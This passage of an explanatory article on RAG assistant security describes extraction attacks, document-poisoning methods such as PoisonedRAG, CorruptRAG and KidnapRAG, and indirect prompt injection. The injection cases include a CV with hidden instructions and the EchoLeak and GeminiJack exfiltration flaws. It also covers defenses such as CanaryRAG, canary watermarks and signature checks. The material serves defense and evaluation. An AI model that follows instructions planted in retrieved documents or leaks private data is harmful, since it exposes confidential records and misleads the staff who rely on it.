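|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | 36.3% |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | Gemma 2 2B | 98.8% | 33.8% |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research) | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 30.6% |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research) | Gemma 2 2B | 99.1% | 33.2% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | 62.3% |
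| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | Gemma 2 2B | 99.7% | 31.0% |

The number of questions doesn't explain the whole gap, because the retrievers and other settings also differed. An agency testing its own assistant can ask as many questions as it likes, so the exam looks like the better choice. The five-query test is more useful for showing what outsiders could do, since a limit of ten questions a day wouldn't stop it.

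Filters do little to stop either test. Guan and colleagues' questions passed three commercial or open-source detectors at least 99.7% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues tried Mirabel, a detector that looks for questions unusually close to one stored document. It flagged 45% to 99% of their test questions, depending on the collection. It also flagged 52% to 88% of ordinary questions, since real users often ask about one particular document too.

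### Stored, or already known?

A correct answer can come from the store or from the model's training. If an agency's travel policy is on its public website, a model may answer questions about it correctly without a store.

The clearest way to tell whether a leak comes from the retrieved text is to ask the same questions with retrieval switched off. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.801–0.936 to 0.483–0.524, which is about what guessing gives. The questions still contained the summary, so the higher scores had come from the retrieved text, not the summary.

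That result is an average over many documents. For a single letter, the agency should compare that letter's score with and without retrieval. If the agency fine-tuned the model on the same personnel files, a high score without retrieval may mean the weights hold the letter's details as well. An outsider can't switch retrieval off, but could ask the same model the questions without the store, only if they know which model it is and can access it.

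The test also works better with specific questions. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their specific questions with general ones on the same topic, the AUC fell by 0.109 to 0.214. Their test systems had instructions to say "I don't know" when the retrieved text wasn't enough. An assistant that guesses instead would probably be harder to test this way.

Near-copies can make this test's results misleading, as they do in tests of fine-tuned models. The store might hold a draft of Ms Okafor's letter, or a manager's summary with the same dates. To check, the agency can remove the letter and every known copy of it, then repeat the exam. If the score stays high, some other file still contains the information. Nguyen and colleagues say short or generic documents are also difficult to test, because they don't support enough distinctive questions.

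If the permission filter works, an account that may not read Ms Okafor's letter should get no better exam score than the system gets with retrieval switched off or the letter removed. This gives the agency a stricter permission test than one planted code, because it checks 28 details of a real document.

### Markers that catch bulk copying

A permission filter doesn't stop people from copying everything they are allowed to read. When a company sells access to an assistant built on its own documents, every customer may be allowed to get answers from the whole store, and one of them could use those answers to reconstruct it. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense against this called CanaryRAG.

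The software inserts short random strings into the retrieved chunks just before the chunks join the prompt, by default at the start of each sentence. The stored documents don't change. The strings are irrelevant to a question about a headache, for example, so a normal answer leaves them out. A model that copies the text word for word tends to copy the strings too, and the software stops the answer as soon as one appears. It holds back each piece of text until it has checked the next, so that it can catch a string split across two pieces.

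An attacker who knows about the markers can tell the model to omit them, or to write the answer in a code that hides them. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second path at the same time. A smaller model receives one of the retrieved chunks, with its markers, and an instruction to copy it out, followed by the user's message. If the message tells the model to drop or disguise the markers, they will probably be missing from this copy too, and the system detects the attack. It releases an answer only if the normal path's output contains no markers and the second path's output contains enough of them, usually all or all but one.

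Xie and colleagues tested it on three assistants with 500 chunks each. They used RAG-Thief and PoR (they call it Pirates), two of the attacks compared in *LeakDojo*, and allowed up to 1,500 attempts. A chunk counted as recovered if the attacker's version was close to the original in both wording and meaning. The other defenses were a reranker that filters out less relevant chunks, a summarizer that condenses chunks before they reach the model, and RAGFort, which reorganises the index to separate topics and restricts how the model writes its answer.

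| Store and attack | No defense | Reranker | Summarizer | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor, PoR | 97.4% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% | 1.6% |
| ChatDoctor, RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% |
| Mini-Wikipedia, PoR | 78.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% | 42.4% | 5.4% |
| Mini-Wikipedia, RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 48.0% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% |
| Mini-BioASQ, PoR | 71.0% | 70.6% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
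| Mini-BioASQ, RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 62.6% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Computation, relative to no defense | 1.00 | 1.06 | 4.80 | 3.25 | 1.90 |

On ChatDoctor, a collection of medical conversations, PoR recovered 487 of the 500 chunks without a defense and 8 with CanaryRAG. The reranker barely reduced leakage, presumably because the attacker's questions were relevant to the chunks they retrieved. Summarizing nearly matched CanaryRAG in one of the six tests but did poorly in most of the others, and it took two and a half times the computation. CanaryRAG takes 1.9 times the computation of an undefended system, though users hardly notice the delay because its two paths run in parallel.

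Xie and colleagues then attacked ChatDoctor with requests adapted to the defense. Both versions put the request to copy after a harmless first task, so that the second path would start normally.

| Attack | Detected without the second path | Detected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request to copy | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Tells the model to leave out the markers | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Disguises the output, for example by encoding it | 23.4% | 95.6% |

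Testers who plant markers in a store, run some attacks and search the answers for the markers are using only the first path. The middle column shows that this search would have missed more than three quarters of the attacks when the output was disguised.

Between 0.08% and 0.15% of ordinary questions set off false alarms. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms. If the limit were three alarms and the false alarm rate were 0.15%, about one honest user in 2,000 would be blocked over 100 questions. An attacker whose requests each have a 5.9% chance of escaping detection would have about a one in six chance of getting at least one through before the third alarm. Both calculations assume that the result of one question doesn't affect the chances for the next. In practice, an attacker who finds a wording that works can keep using it, and a user who needs exact quotations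 may set off the alarm every time. Staff sometimes need the exact words of a leave policy, so the agency would have to omit the markers from its policies.

CanaryRAG is much less suited to protecting a single private fact. If an employee asks when Ms Okafor is due back and the assistant replies with a date in a normal sentence, the answer contains no marker. The question doesn't interfere with the second path, so both checks pass. Xie and colleagues say they aim to prevent large-scale reconstruction and don't guarantee the privacy of any individual fact, and they note that extracting a store one fact at a time is very inefficient. That is a reasonable position for a company protecting a whole database, but it doesn't help when a curious colleague wants only one date, as may happen.

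### Showing that someone else's system uses a dataset

Planted markers can also reveal that data has left the organisation. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance for financial firms, recommends putting unique strings in the data a firm sends to an outside model provider, then watching for them in the model's responses, external logs and internet forums. If one turns up, the firm should find the source, work out how much leaked and consider cutting off the service.

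A plain string won't help a data owner much if someone else has loaded the data into their own RAG system, because the assistant will normally leave the string out of its answers, which is the behaviour CanaryRAG relies on. A statistical watermark can carry over into ordinary answers. The software generating the text randomly divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves and slightly favours the green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone who has the list of green words can count them. When another model answers from the watermarked text, it tends to reuse some of the same words.

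*Ward*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, uses a watermarked model to paraphrase every document in a dataset. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, leave the real documents unchanged and add a few fictional ones, called canaries. To make a canary, they take a document from the dataset, note its topic, style and length, and invent new people or things to write about. A watermarked model then writes the canary, and another model writes a question that only this canary can answer. Because the subject doesn't exist anywhere else, the question reliably retrieves the canary. In their main test, the questions retrieved all 500 canaries, even from a store with about 8 million other documents.

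To check a suspect system, the owner asks the questions, joins the answers together and computes

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *G* is the number of green ones. If 12 answers contain 600 tokens, about 300 should be green by chance. Finding 340 gives a *z* of 3.3, which would happen by luck about once in 2,000 times. A single 50-token answer with the same share of green tokens has a *z* of only 0.9, which is no evidence at all. The formula treats every token as a separate coin flip. A green word that keeps recurring breaks that assumption, so a careful owner would also run the test on systems that certainly don't have the data.

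With a false positive rate of 1%, Liu and colleagues used canaries to detect the use of a medical dataset 29.4% of the time with one question and every time with 12. Their version of *Ward*, which adds a watermark by paraphrasing, detected it 79.2% of the time with 12. The gap was far wider on posts from a forum about mathematical software, where ten questions were enough with canaries and *Ward* detected use only 4.9% of the time. Technical text leaves little room for rewording, so paraphrasing can't add much of a watermark. Paraphrasing also damages some data. It lowered the share of correct answers about a set of Chinese poems from 90.8% to 71.9%.

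An owner needs very few canaries if they ask several questions about each. One canary and 14 questions gave a detection rate of 96.6%, and five canaries gave 100%. If the agency gave its archive to a contractor, a handful of invented letters might be enough to show later that the contractor had loaded it into an assistant. The test would show only that the canaries were in the contractor's store, not which of the real letters were there with them.

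Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a thief could look for the canaries by checking whether the people and things in them exist, though this is difficult with private data. They also warn that someone could misuse the method to make false claims of ownership. An owner can guard against that suspicion by depositing the canaries and the word list with a third party before releasing the data. Heavy rewriting could weaken the watermark, so there is reason to plant distinctive facts as well, as *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) does. Authorized users can also retrieve the false documents, so the agency should keep its invented letters out of its own assistant. Otherwise, an employee may get an answer based on an invented leave decision.

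## How do poisoned documents change a system's answers?

A test letter left in the store can mislead an employee by accident. An attacker can also plant a false document there, without changing the model, its instructions or the employee's account. Suppose the attacker adds a forged memo that gives eight weeks as the limit on parental leave to the agency's files. When the employee asks whether she can take more than twelve weeks, the retriever returns the memo along with the real policy, and the assistant may tell her that the limit is eight.

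### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024 preprint; USENIX Security 2025) introduced this kind of attack and derived two conditions for a poisoned document. The retriever must return it for the attacker's target question, and its text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. If an employee asks about leave, a forged memo about parking permits would never reach the prompt. A document that only repeated the employee's question would almost certainly reach it, but would give the model no false answer to repeat.

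Zou and colleagues tested several kinds of planted text on a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For each of 100 factual questions, they chose a false answer and planted five texts. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the output the attacker wanted.

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
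| Random characters tuned to match questions | 99% | 1% |
| Characters tuned only to force the false answer | 0% | 2% |
| A plausible false passage | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG: wording close to the question plus a false passage | 96% | 97% |

The first three kinds of text each met only one condition, and almost all of them failed. PoisonedRAG's texts met both, even though the attacker could not read the store or query any part of the system. The attack succeeded for 99% of questions on a store of 5.2 million passages and 91% on one of 8.8 million.

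The 97% is less surprising given that 96% of the retrieved chunks were planted. The retriever returned five chunks per question, so the average prompt contained 4.8 poisoned chunks and 0.2 genuine ones. The prompt rarely included a correct passage to contradict the false ones. At the agency, the equivalent would be an employee's question about leave that retrieved five forged memos and none of the actual policy.

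A text on the right subject doesn't need special wording to change an answer. In the store of 5.2 million passages, the retriever returned 99% of the plainly worded false passages, and they changed the answer to every question. An outdated leave policy could therefore mislead the assistant in the same way, even without an attacker.

### Why a large store gives little protection

The retriever ranks chunks by their similarity to the question, so a poisoned chunk competes only with chunks on the same subject. If the agency adds 100,000 old appraisals to its store, hardly any will be closer to a question about parental leave than the forged memo is. The memo competes with the leave policy, its list of exceptions and a few letters, and there may be only three or four such competitors however large the store becomes.

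Poisoned chunks compete with genuine ones for a place in the prompt and then for influence over the answer. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question. When the system retrieved more than five chunks, genuine ones filled the remaining places and the attack succeeded less often.

Few of the passages a system retrieves can be genuine ones that answer the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked the top five passages for 50 ordinary questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and found that fewer than three supported the correct answer for most questions. Planting one PoisonedRAG text per question instead of five succeeded for 69% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as the system's model. Adding correct passages to the prompt cut the success rate to 14%.

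The effect of poisoning also depends on what the document store contains. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which compares poisoning across different collections, reports a preliminary case study on 156,000 documents from a network-security company. Attacks that ignored the company's material never succeeded, but the retriever always ranked documents tailored to that material first or second. A former employee would have no trouble imitating the agency's memos, though a stranger might.

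Limiting a system to a specialised subject does not by itself protect it from poisoned documents. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation Within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, tested 225 combinations of document collection, retriever, question and planted information in medicine. The retrievers reliably returned the planted documents for the attacker's chosen questions. An attacker can start with text that matches a question and add a good deal of other content without losing the match.

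### Attacks with a single document

Planting five documents for every question takes a lot of work and is easy to notice, so Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG, which uses only one. The document describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. In a forged memo of this kind, the attacker would acknowledge the twelve-week rule and claim that a later decision had replaced it.

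The attack succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions, depending on its version, the question set and which of four OpenAI models wrote the answers. The newest of those models, GPT-4o-mini, is now old. Adding correct passages helped much less than it did against PoisonedRAG, lowering one version's success rate only from 97% to 80%. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference.

Genuine chunks help much less when the poisoned one gives the model a reason to disregard them. The agency can't solve this by telling the assistant to distrust any document that claims to replace another, because real policies do replace each other. It could instead give the model reliable information about who issued each document and when, taken from the filing system rather than the document's own text.

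Other single-document attacks give the model different reasons to believe the false answer. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuthChain, which adds signs of authority and also works on questions that require several linked facts. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) introduces an attack of the same name, which uses a passage of at most 100 words to name the correct answer and explicitly reject it. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared it with four earlier attacks on eight models from four vendors. DenialRAG had the highest success rate on Mistral-7B for all three question sets, but other attacks did better on some of the other models. Testing with only one attack could therefore miss that a system is vulnerable.

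A high rank in the search results doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an invented account of why the accepted answer had changed, backed by invented endorsements. On one question set, a poisoned document ranked first for only 47% of questions, but the attack succeeded for 86% to 91%, depending on the model. With PoisonedRAG, a poisoned document ranked first for 90% of questions, but the attack succeeded for only 30% to 46%.

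This comparison needs some caution because the store for that question set contained only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 poisoned ones. Lu and colleagues also counted any poisoned document as a hit, even one written for a different question. In a separate test with 1,000 to 100,000 genuine documents, ToxicRAG's success varied less with the size of the store than CorruptRAG's. They chose the extra documents at random, so few would have competed with the poisoned ones.

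### What counts as a success

Zou et al. and Zhurekbay et al. counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. By that rule, "one memo gives eight weeks, but the current policy allows more" counts as a successful attack, even though it would help the employee. When Zou et al. checked the responses by hand, the manual and automatic success rates were usually within a few percentage points of each other, but in one case the automatic rate was 96% and the manual rate was 88%. The gap could be wider for models that discuss conflicting sources.

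*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examines this problem in tests of defenses. It checks whether the system endorsed the attacker's answer, and whether the defense introduced errors of its own or changed answers when there was no poison. For these checks, the evaluation saves four matched answers to each question, which testers can later rescore in a different way. Aggregate rates of attack success and accuracy would not show which answers had changed.

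### Four aims

Attackers may want something other than a specific false answer.

| Aim | What might happen at the agency | Why a test can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen false answer | The assistant gives eight weeks as the limit on leave | Nobody asks the targeted question |
| A slanted opinion | The assistant favours one pension provider when staff ask for a comparison | Every sentence may be true, so there is no wrong answer to search for |
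| A refusal to answer | The assistant tells staff that it can't help with complaints about managers | It looks like caution or a gap in the files |
| Behaviour set off by a trigger | The assistant answers normally until a question names a certain project | Questions without the trigger get normal answers |

Nearly all the success rates in this literature measure how often a system gives a false answer the attacker chose, because a computer can score that easily. They are weak evidence of how well an attacker could slant an opinion. Tran and colleagues describe an attack that plants biased documents and later feeds the system's own biased answers back into the document store. An assistant that saves its answers for reuse might add some of those biased answers to the store without the attacker's help.

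Poisoned documents can make a system refuse to answer. As a precaution, builders usually tell a RAG system to say when the retrieved text doesn't support an answer, and an attacker can plant a "blocker" document that triggers this response. Greater caution may help a model resist false answers while making it more likely to refuse because of a blocker.

An attacker can make a poisoned document similar only to questions that contain a certain word or phrase, called a trigger, so that the system doesn't retrieve it for other questions. Random testing will often miss such a document when the trigger is rare. If one question in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen questions has about a 9.5% chance of including it.

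An attacker can also build a trigger into the retriever or the language model during training. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a model with such a trigger disclosed retrieved documents in up to 94% of attempts. An embedding model or fine-tuned language model that an agency downloads may therefore be poisoned, even if every document in the agency's store is genuine.

### How much does a reranker help?

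Most of these experiments passed the retriever's results directly to the language model. Many working systems have a reranker in between, and Yang, Liang and colleagues measured its effect in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026). They planted five poisoned documents for each of 500 questions. The retriever fetched 100 candidates, the reranker passed on the five it ranked highest, and Llama 3 8B wrote the answer. They had trained the reranker only on harmless data.

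| Attack | Success without a reranker | Success with a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Plausible false passage | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| Adapted attack, without access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
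| Adapted attack, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

A text can score well with the retriever just by containing the question, but a reranker processes the question and text together and can give an incoherent text a low score. Yang and colleagues also appended the question to every candidate before reranking, which removed the advantage of poisoned texts that already contained it. Their results are for both steps combined, so reranking alone may give less protection.

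In the table, the reranker appears to penalise clumsy text more than false text. It nearly eliminated the CorruptRAG template but let through much more of the same content after a language model had rewritten it. Plain false passages, which had no artificial opening, lost only a quarter of their success. This makes sense because a reranker scores passages for relevance and has no separate record of the agency's leave limit, so a well-written forgery about parental leave would still score highly for a question on that subject.

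Yang and colleagues then designed attacks that account for rerankers. These brought the success rate back up to 63.0% when the attacker had no access to the reranker and 72.2% when the attacker had access. The reranker still had some effect, since the no-access attack succeeded for 91.8% of questions when the system had no reranker. Across three question sets, two rerankers and three models, the no-access attack's success rate ranged from 35.0% to 86.8%. An attacker with access who used only a single document succeeded for 58.6% of questions on the main set and 31.6% on another.

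More competition among documents also weakened the adapted attack without access, whose success rate fell from 76.4% to 63.0% when the retriever gave the reranker 100 candidates instead of 40.

The tests used questions with short, definite answers and models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With a reranker and no attack, Llama 3 8B still got only 37.4% of the main questions right under the study's scoring. An agency would probably not deploy a system that inaccurate, so the percentages from these tests are more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting the risk to a good assistant.

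### Retriever, chunks, sources and model

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations, covering every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three numbers of retrieved chunks, three arrangements of sources, two chunk sizes, two amounts of overlap between chunks and two language models. They used the same 100 pairs of similar questions throughout and estimated the average effect of each choice.

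The retrievers were keyword search, embedding search and a graph-based method that follows links between related documents. The effects below are in percentage points. Pereira and colleagues list only the five largest effects on each outcome, so some entries are upper limits.

| Change | Chance that poison is among the retrieved chunks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based search instead of keyword search | −17.0 | −14.3 |
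| Embedding search instead of keyword search | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| Five chunks instead of two | +9.2 | Less than 4.4 either way |
| A second source | Less than 4.0 either way | −4.4 |
| Poison in two sources instead of one | Less than 4.0 either way | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | None, since the model acts after retrieval | +16.9 |

The choice of language model had the largest effect on the attack's success. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined to answer less often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout and repeated the false answer more often. Builders often choose a model that seldom says "I don't know", because users find that response annoying, but such a model may also be easier to mislead.

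The second source was a copy of the same dataset. When the copy was clean, it supplied more genuine passages, and the attack's success fell by 4.4 points. If the attacker had poisoned both copies, the two effects add up to a 1.8-point increase, which erases the benefit of the second source. A backup or mirror that automatically copies new documents would not protect the system, because it would copy the forged memo too.

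Retrieving more chunks had opposite effects in two of these experiments. In Pereira and colleagues' experiment, it made poison more likely to reach the prompt, but in Zou and colleagues' experiment, it made the PoisonedRAG attack less successful. The results differ because of where the poison ranked to begin with. If it ranks fourth, a system that retrieves two chunks leaves it out, while one that retrieves five includes it. If it already ranks first, retrieving more chunks can only add genuine passages or more poison. An agency can't choose a safe number of chunks to retrieve without knowing how many good chunks exist for its typical questions.

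Chunk size and overlap made little difference within the narrow ranges that Pereira and colleagues tried. Keyword search was generally the most exposed, but the advantage of the other two methods depended heavily on the dataset. The interaction between dataset and retriever was the strongest in the study, so the agency would have to test its own documents to learn which retriever suits them.

### Newer models and repeated searches

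None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which tested AI agents that solve computer-security challenges using a store of write-ups. A single poisoned write-up could change how an agent approached a challenge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some of the false claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted, but other false claims still misled it.

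When the poisoning failed, it was often because the agent found the write-up but rejected its reasoning. This is encouraging for claims that a model can check against general knowledge about computers. But a model can't use general knowledge to check whether the agency allows eight weeks of leave or twelve, so better models may do much less to protect private facts than public ones.

Many newer systems use agents that search several times before answering. The agent reads the first results, decides what is missing and writes the next query. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 32 to 70 billion parameters in two such systems. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded for only 0% to 10% of questions, because the agents tended to return to the original question and look for other evidence.

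Choi and colleagues then built an attack for these agents out of several documents, each of which leads the agent to search for the next. It succeeded for 23% to 78% of questions. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document:

| Model | Correct with no attack | Correct under PoisonedRAG | PoisonedRAG success | Correct under KidnapRAG | KidnapRAG success |
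|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 44% | 8% | 20% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 8% | 20% | 64% |
| QwQ-32B | 71% | 64% | 4% | 35% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 68% | 57% | 9% | 46% | 23% |

Poisoned documents can stop a system from answering correctly even when they don't produce the attacker's answer. With Qwen2.5-32B, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer for 8% of the questions, but correct answers fell by 24 percentage points. A wrong leave limit misleads an employee whether or not the attacker chose it. A test should therefore record the loss of correct answers as well as the attack success rate.

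In these runs, the attacker tried to make the agent give the same harmful response to every question. That response would be out of place in research on orchids, for example, and an agent might accept a plausible false answer more readily. The choice of target may partly explain the low figures for PoisonedRAG.

The new attack depended on its sequence of documents. When Choi and colleagues merged them into one, the success rate against QwQ-32B on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 6%. The attack still worked when the attacker couldn't see the agent's intermediate searches, but less well in most cases, succeeding 23% to 38% of the time. Choi and colleagues assumed that the search system would index the attacker's pages. On the open web, those pages would have to compete with established sites, but in an office's document store they would compete only with the documents filed there.

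### Documents that carry instructions

A poisoned document can also contain instructions for the model. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions come from a document instead of the user. The model may follow them because the builder's rules, the user's question and the retrieved chunks all reach it as text in a single prompt. Developers train models to treat retrieved text only as information, but no model does so perfectly.

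In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a single document containing a plain instruction to give a false answer succeeded for 64% to 95% of questions. Such documents are often easier to recognise than false facts, and the reranker that Yang and colleagues tested removed nearly all of them. They are still dangerous because attackers can also use them to instruct the assistant to search for other files, include their contents in a reply or, if it has the necessary tools, send a message.

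Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV's text where a human reader won't notice it. The personnel office files the CV, and an officer later asks the assistant to compare the candidates. The retriever returns the CV along with confidential notes on the other applicants. If the model follows the instruction, it may include the notes in output that leaves the agency.

A permission filter doesn't prevent this, because the officer is allowed to read every chunk in the prompt and the filter doesn't control where the answer goes. For data to escape, the prompt has to contain both the private text and the attacker's instruction, and the system has to offer a way to send the text out. This can be a link that the user clicks or an image that the user's software loads automatically, since the image's address can contain the stolen text.

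The best-known case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retriever could add the email to the prompt. Copilot could then put internal data in the address of an image, and the employee's software would send that data to the attacker when it requested the image, without the employee clicking anything. The email also got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

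In December 2025, another security company, Noma Security, disclosed a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise similar to the one in Microsoft's product, and named it GeminiJack. An attacker could place the instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, and an employee's routine search could trigger them. Google changed how the product handled retrieved content. Researchers found both flaws by attacking the systems themselves, so the cases show what an attacker could have done but aren't evidence that anyone lost data.

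Builders can reduce the risk without relying on the model to recognise every planted instruction. They can stop the assistant's answers from loading images or opening links on outside sites, and require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. They can also keep documents from outsiders in a separate store, so that a CV and confidential notes never appear in the same prompt. However, the personnel officer could then no longer have the assistant read them together, as intended.

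## How well can poisoned documents be detected?

A system can catch a forged memo when it enters the store, when the retriever returns it, while the model writes an answer, or after someone reports that answer as wrong. Each stage offers different evidence. At intake, the system has the memo's source but no question to test the memo against. After retrieval, it can compare the memo with other chunks about parental leave, and during generation it can measure how much the memo changes the answer.

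### Checks at intake

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) borrows a method software companies use to protect their updates. A document's publisher computes a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character) and signs it with a secret key. When the document arrives, the agency computes the hash again and checks the signature, so an outsider without a key can't get a forged memo accepted.

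A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved this exact text, not that the text is true. A personnel officer with the key can sign a memo that wrongly gives eight weeks as the leave limit, through malice or a typing error, and the memo will pass the signature check.

Patil therefore adds checks on the content of new documents. One compares a new document's embedding with those of the most trusted documents in the store and flags a similarity between 0.55 and 0.92, which suggests the same subject but different content. Another looks for documents that support the new one, since a real change of policy usually appears in several places. A third flags documents that are unusually far from the average embedding for their subject.

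Patil tested these checks on 500 Wikipedia passages with 200 questions. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defense | Signature check only | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider who hides text in a document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
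| Insider who also knows the content checks | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | Not given | Not given | 17.5% |

The signature check stopped every outsider but made no difference against insiders. The content checks stopped insiders who added documents but not those who edited existing ones. In the test in the last row, Patil changed one number in each of 20 documents, for example from 1788 to 1789. The content checks never ran, because they apply only to new documents. They would probably have missed the edits anyway, since the edited passages had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals. Patil recommends storing the hash of each approved document and requiring fresh approval for any change. Comparing hashes would reveal an edit, but a person would still have to judge whether the new number is right.

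The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Even with no defense, the attacks succeeded for at most 13% of questions, far fewer than in most poisoning experiments. Patil also simulated the signatures and did not test a deployed language model end to end. The content checks rely on the existing documents being clean, and when 10% of the store was already poisoned, 12.9% of attacks succeeded. The reported false positive rate is also zero, but it appears to come from 200 harmless questions, so it doesn't show how often the checks would block a legitimate new document. A genuine amendment to the leave policy has the same subject as the old policy but different content, which is the pattern the similarity check looks for.

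The agency can't demand signatures from job applicants or from people who write to it. Patil handles this by giving each document a trust score, from 1.0 for laws to 0.1 for files of unknown origin, and multiplying a chunk's similarity to the question by that score. An unsigned memo with a similarity of 0.90 then scores 0.09, while an official policy with a similarity of 0.80 and a trust score of 0.8 scores 0.64. The scores of legitimate unsigned letters fall just as far, so the method suits questions about policy better than searches through correspondence.

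Patil also argues that if a share *p* of the store has valid signatures, attackers without a key can succeed at most (1 − *p*) times as often as they would with no defense. This is sound when the store accepts only signed documents, but the limit doesn't follow if it also accepts unsigned ones. Even if 99% of the agency's files are signed, an unsigned memo about parental leave competes only with the few chunks on that subject.

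Hidden text is easier to deal with. The software removes invisible characters, hidden layers and invisible web formatting, then compares the lengths:

hidden share = 1 − (length after cleaning / original length).

Patil's design flags a document when hidden text makes up more than 5% of its characters and blocks it above 20%. An instruction of 200 characters hidden in a CV with 5,000 visible ones makes up 3.8%, so it would raise no alarm. The instruction would still do no harm if the system indexed only the cleaned text, but the version Patil tested removed invisible characters and left the other kinds of hidden text in place.

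### Why fluent poison passes wording checks

Some attacks leave strings of near-gibberish in a document because a program chose the characters to match the retriever. A filter can look for these strings using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity equals *e*ᴸ, where *L* is the average loss per token. If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20.

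A perplexity filter can miss a false memo written by a language model, because perplexity measures only how predictable the wording is. "Eight weeks" is about as predictable as "twelve weeks", whichever is true. The filter may even reject an honest letter full of typing errors and accept a forged memo that uses the agency's standard wording.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested a filter that uses GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of retrieved chunks and removes any that score higher than 99% of harmless chunks. The filter missed every poisoned passage published with PoisonedRAG for one question set. It missed only 6% of the poisoned medical passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated from a template. A wording check may therefore do well in a test only because the poisoned passages were clumsily written.

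### After retrieval: chunks that are too alike

An attacker who plants five memos to support one false claim usually writes five similar texts. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the poisoned chunks were closer to each other than to the honest ones in 896 of 900 cases.

Their filter retrieves ten chunks instead of five, drops near-identical copies and groups the rest by the distance between their embeddings. It then scores each group of three or more:

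suspicion = relevance to the question × ln(number of chunks + 1) / average distance from the group's centre.

Five forged memos with a relevance of 0.9 and an average distance of 0.3 score about 5.4, while three genuine chunks with a relevance of 0.85 and an average distance of 0.5 score about 2.4. The filter removes the group with the highest score, and the model answers from the remaining chunks.

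With Llama 2 13B and five poisoned chunks per question, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA from 77% to 6%. With GPT-5 as the model, the attack succeeded on 0% to 6% of questions across three question sets. These attacks all planted several documents, but the filter won't remove a single forged memo because one document can't form a group of three.

The filter can also mistake harmless documents for poison because they are similar. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a store with no poison, the filter removed 36% of the harmless chunks and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The agency's leave rule might appear in the policy, the staff handbook and an FAQ page. The filter could remove all three and leave the forged memo. In the experiments in *Prevented is Not Protected*, some defenses caused the attacker's claim to appear in answers that did not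 contain it without the defense.

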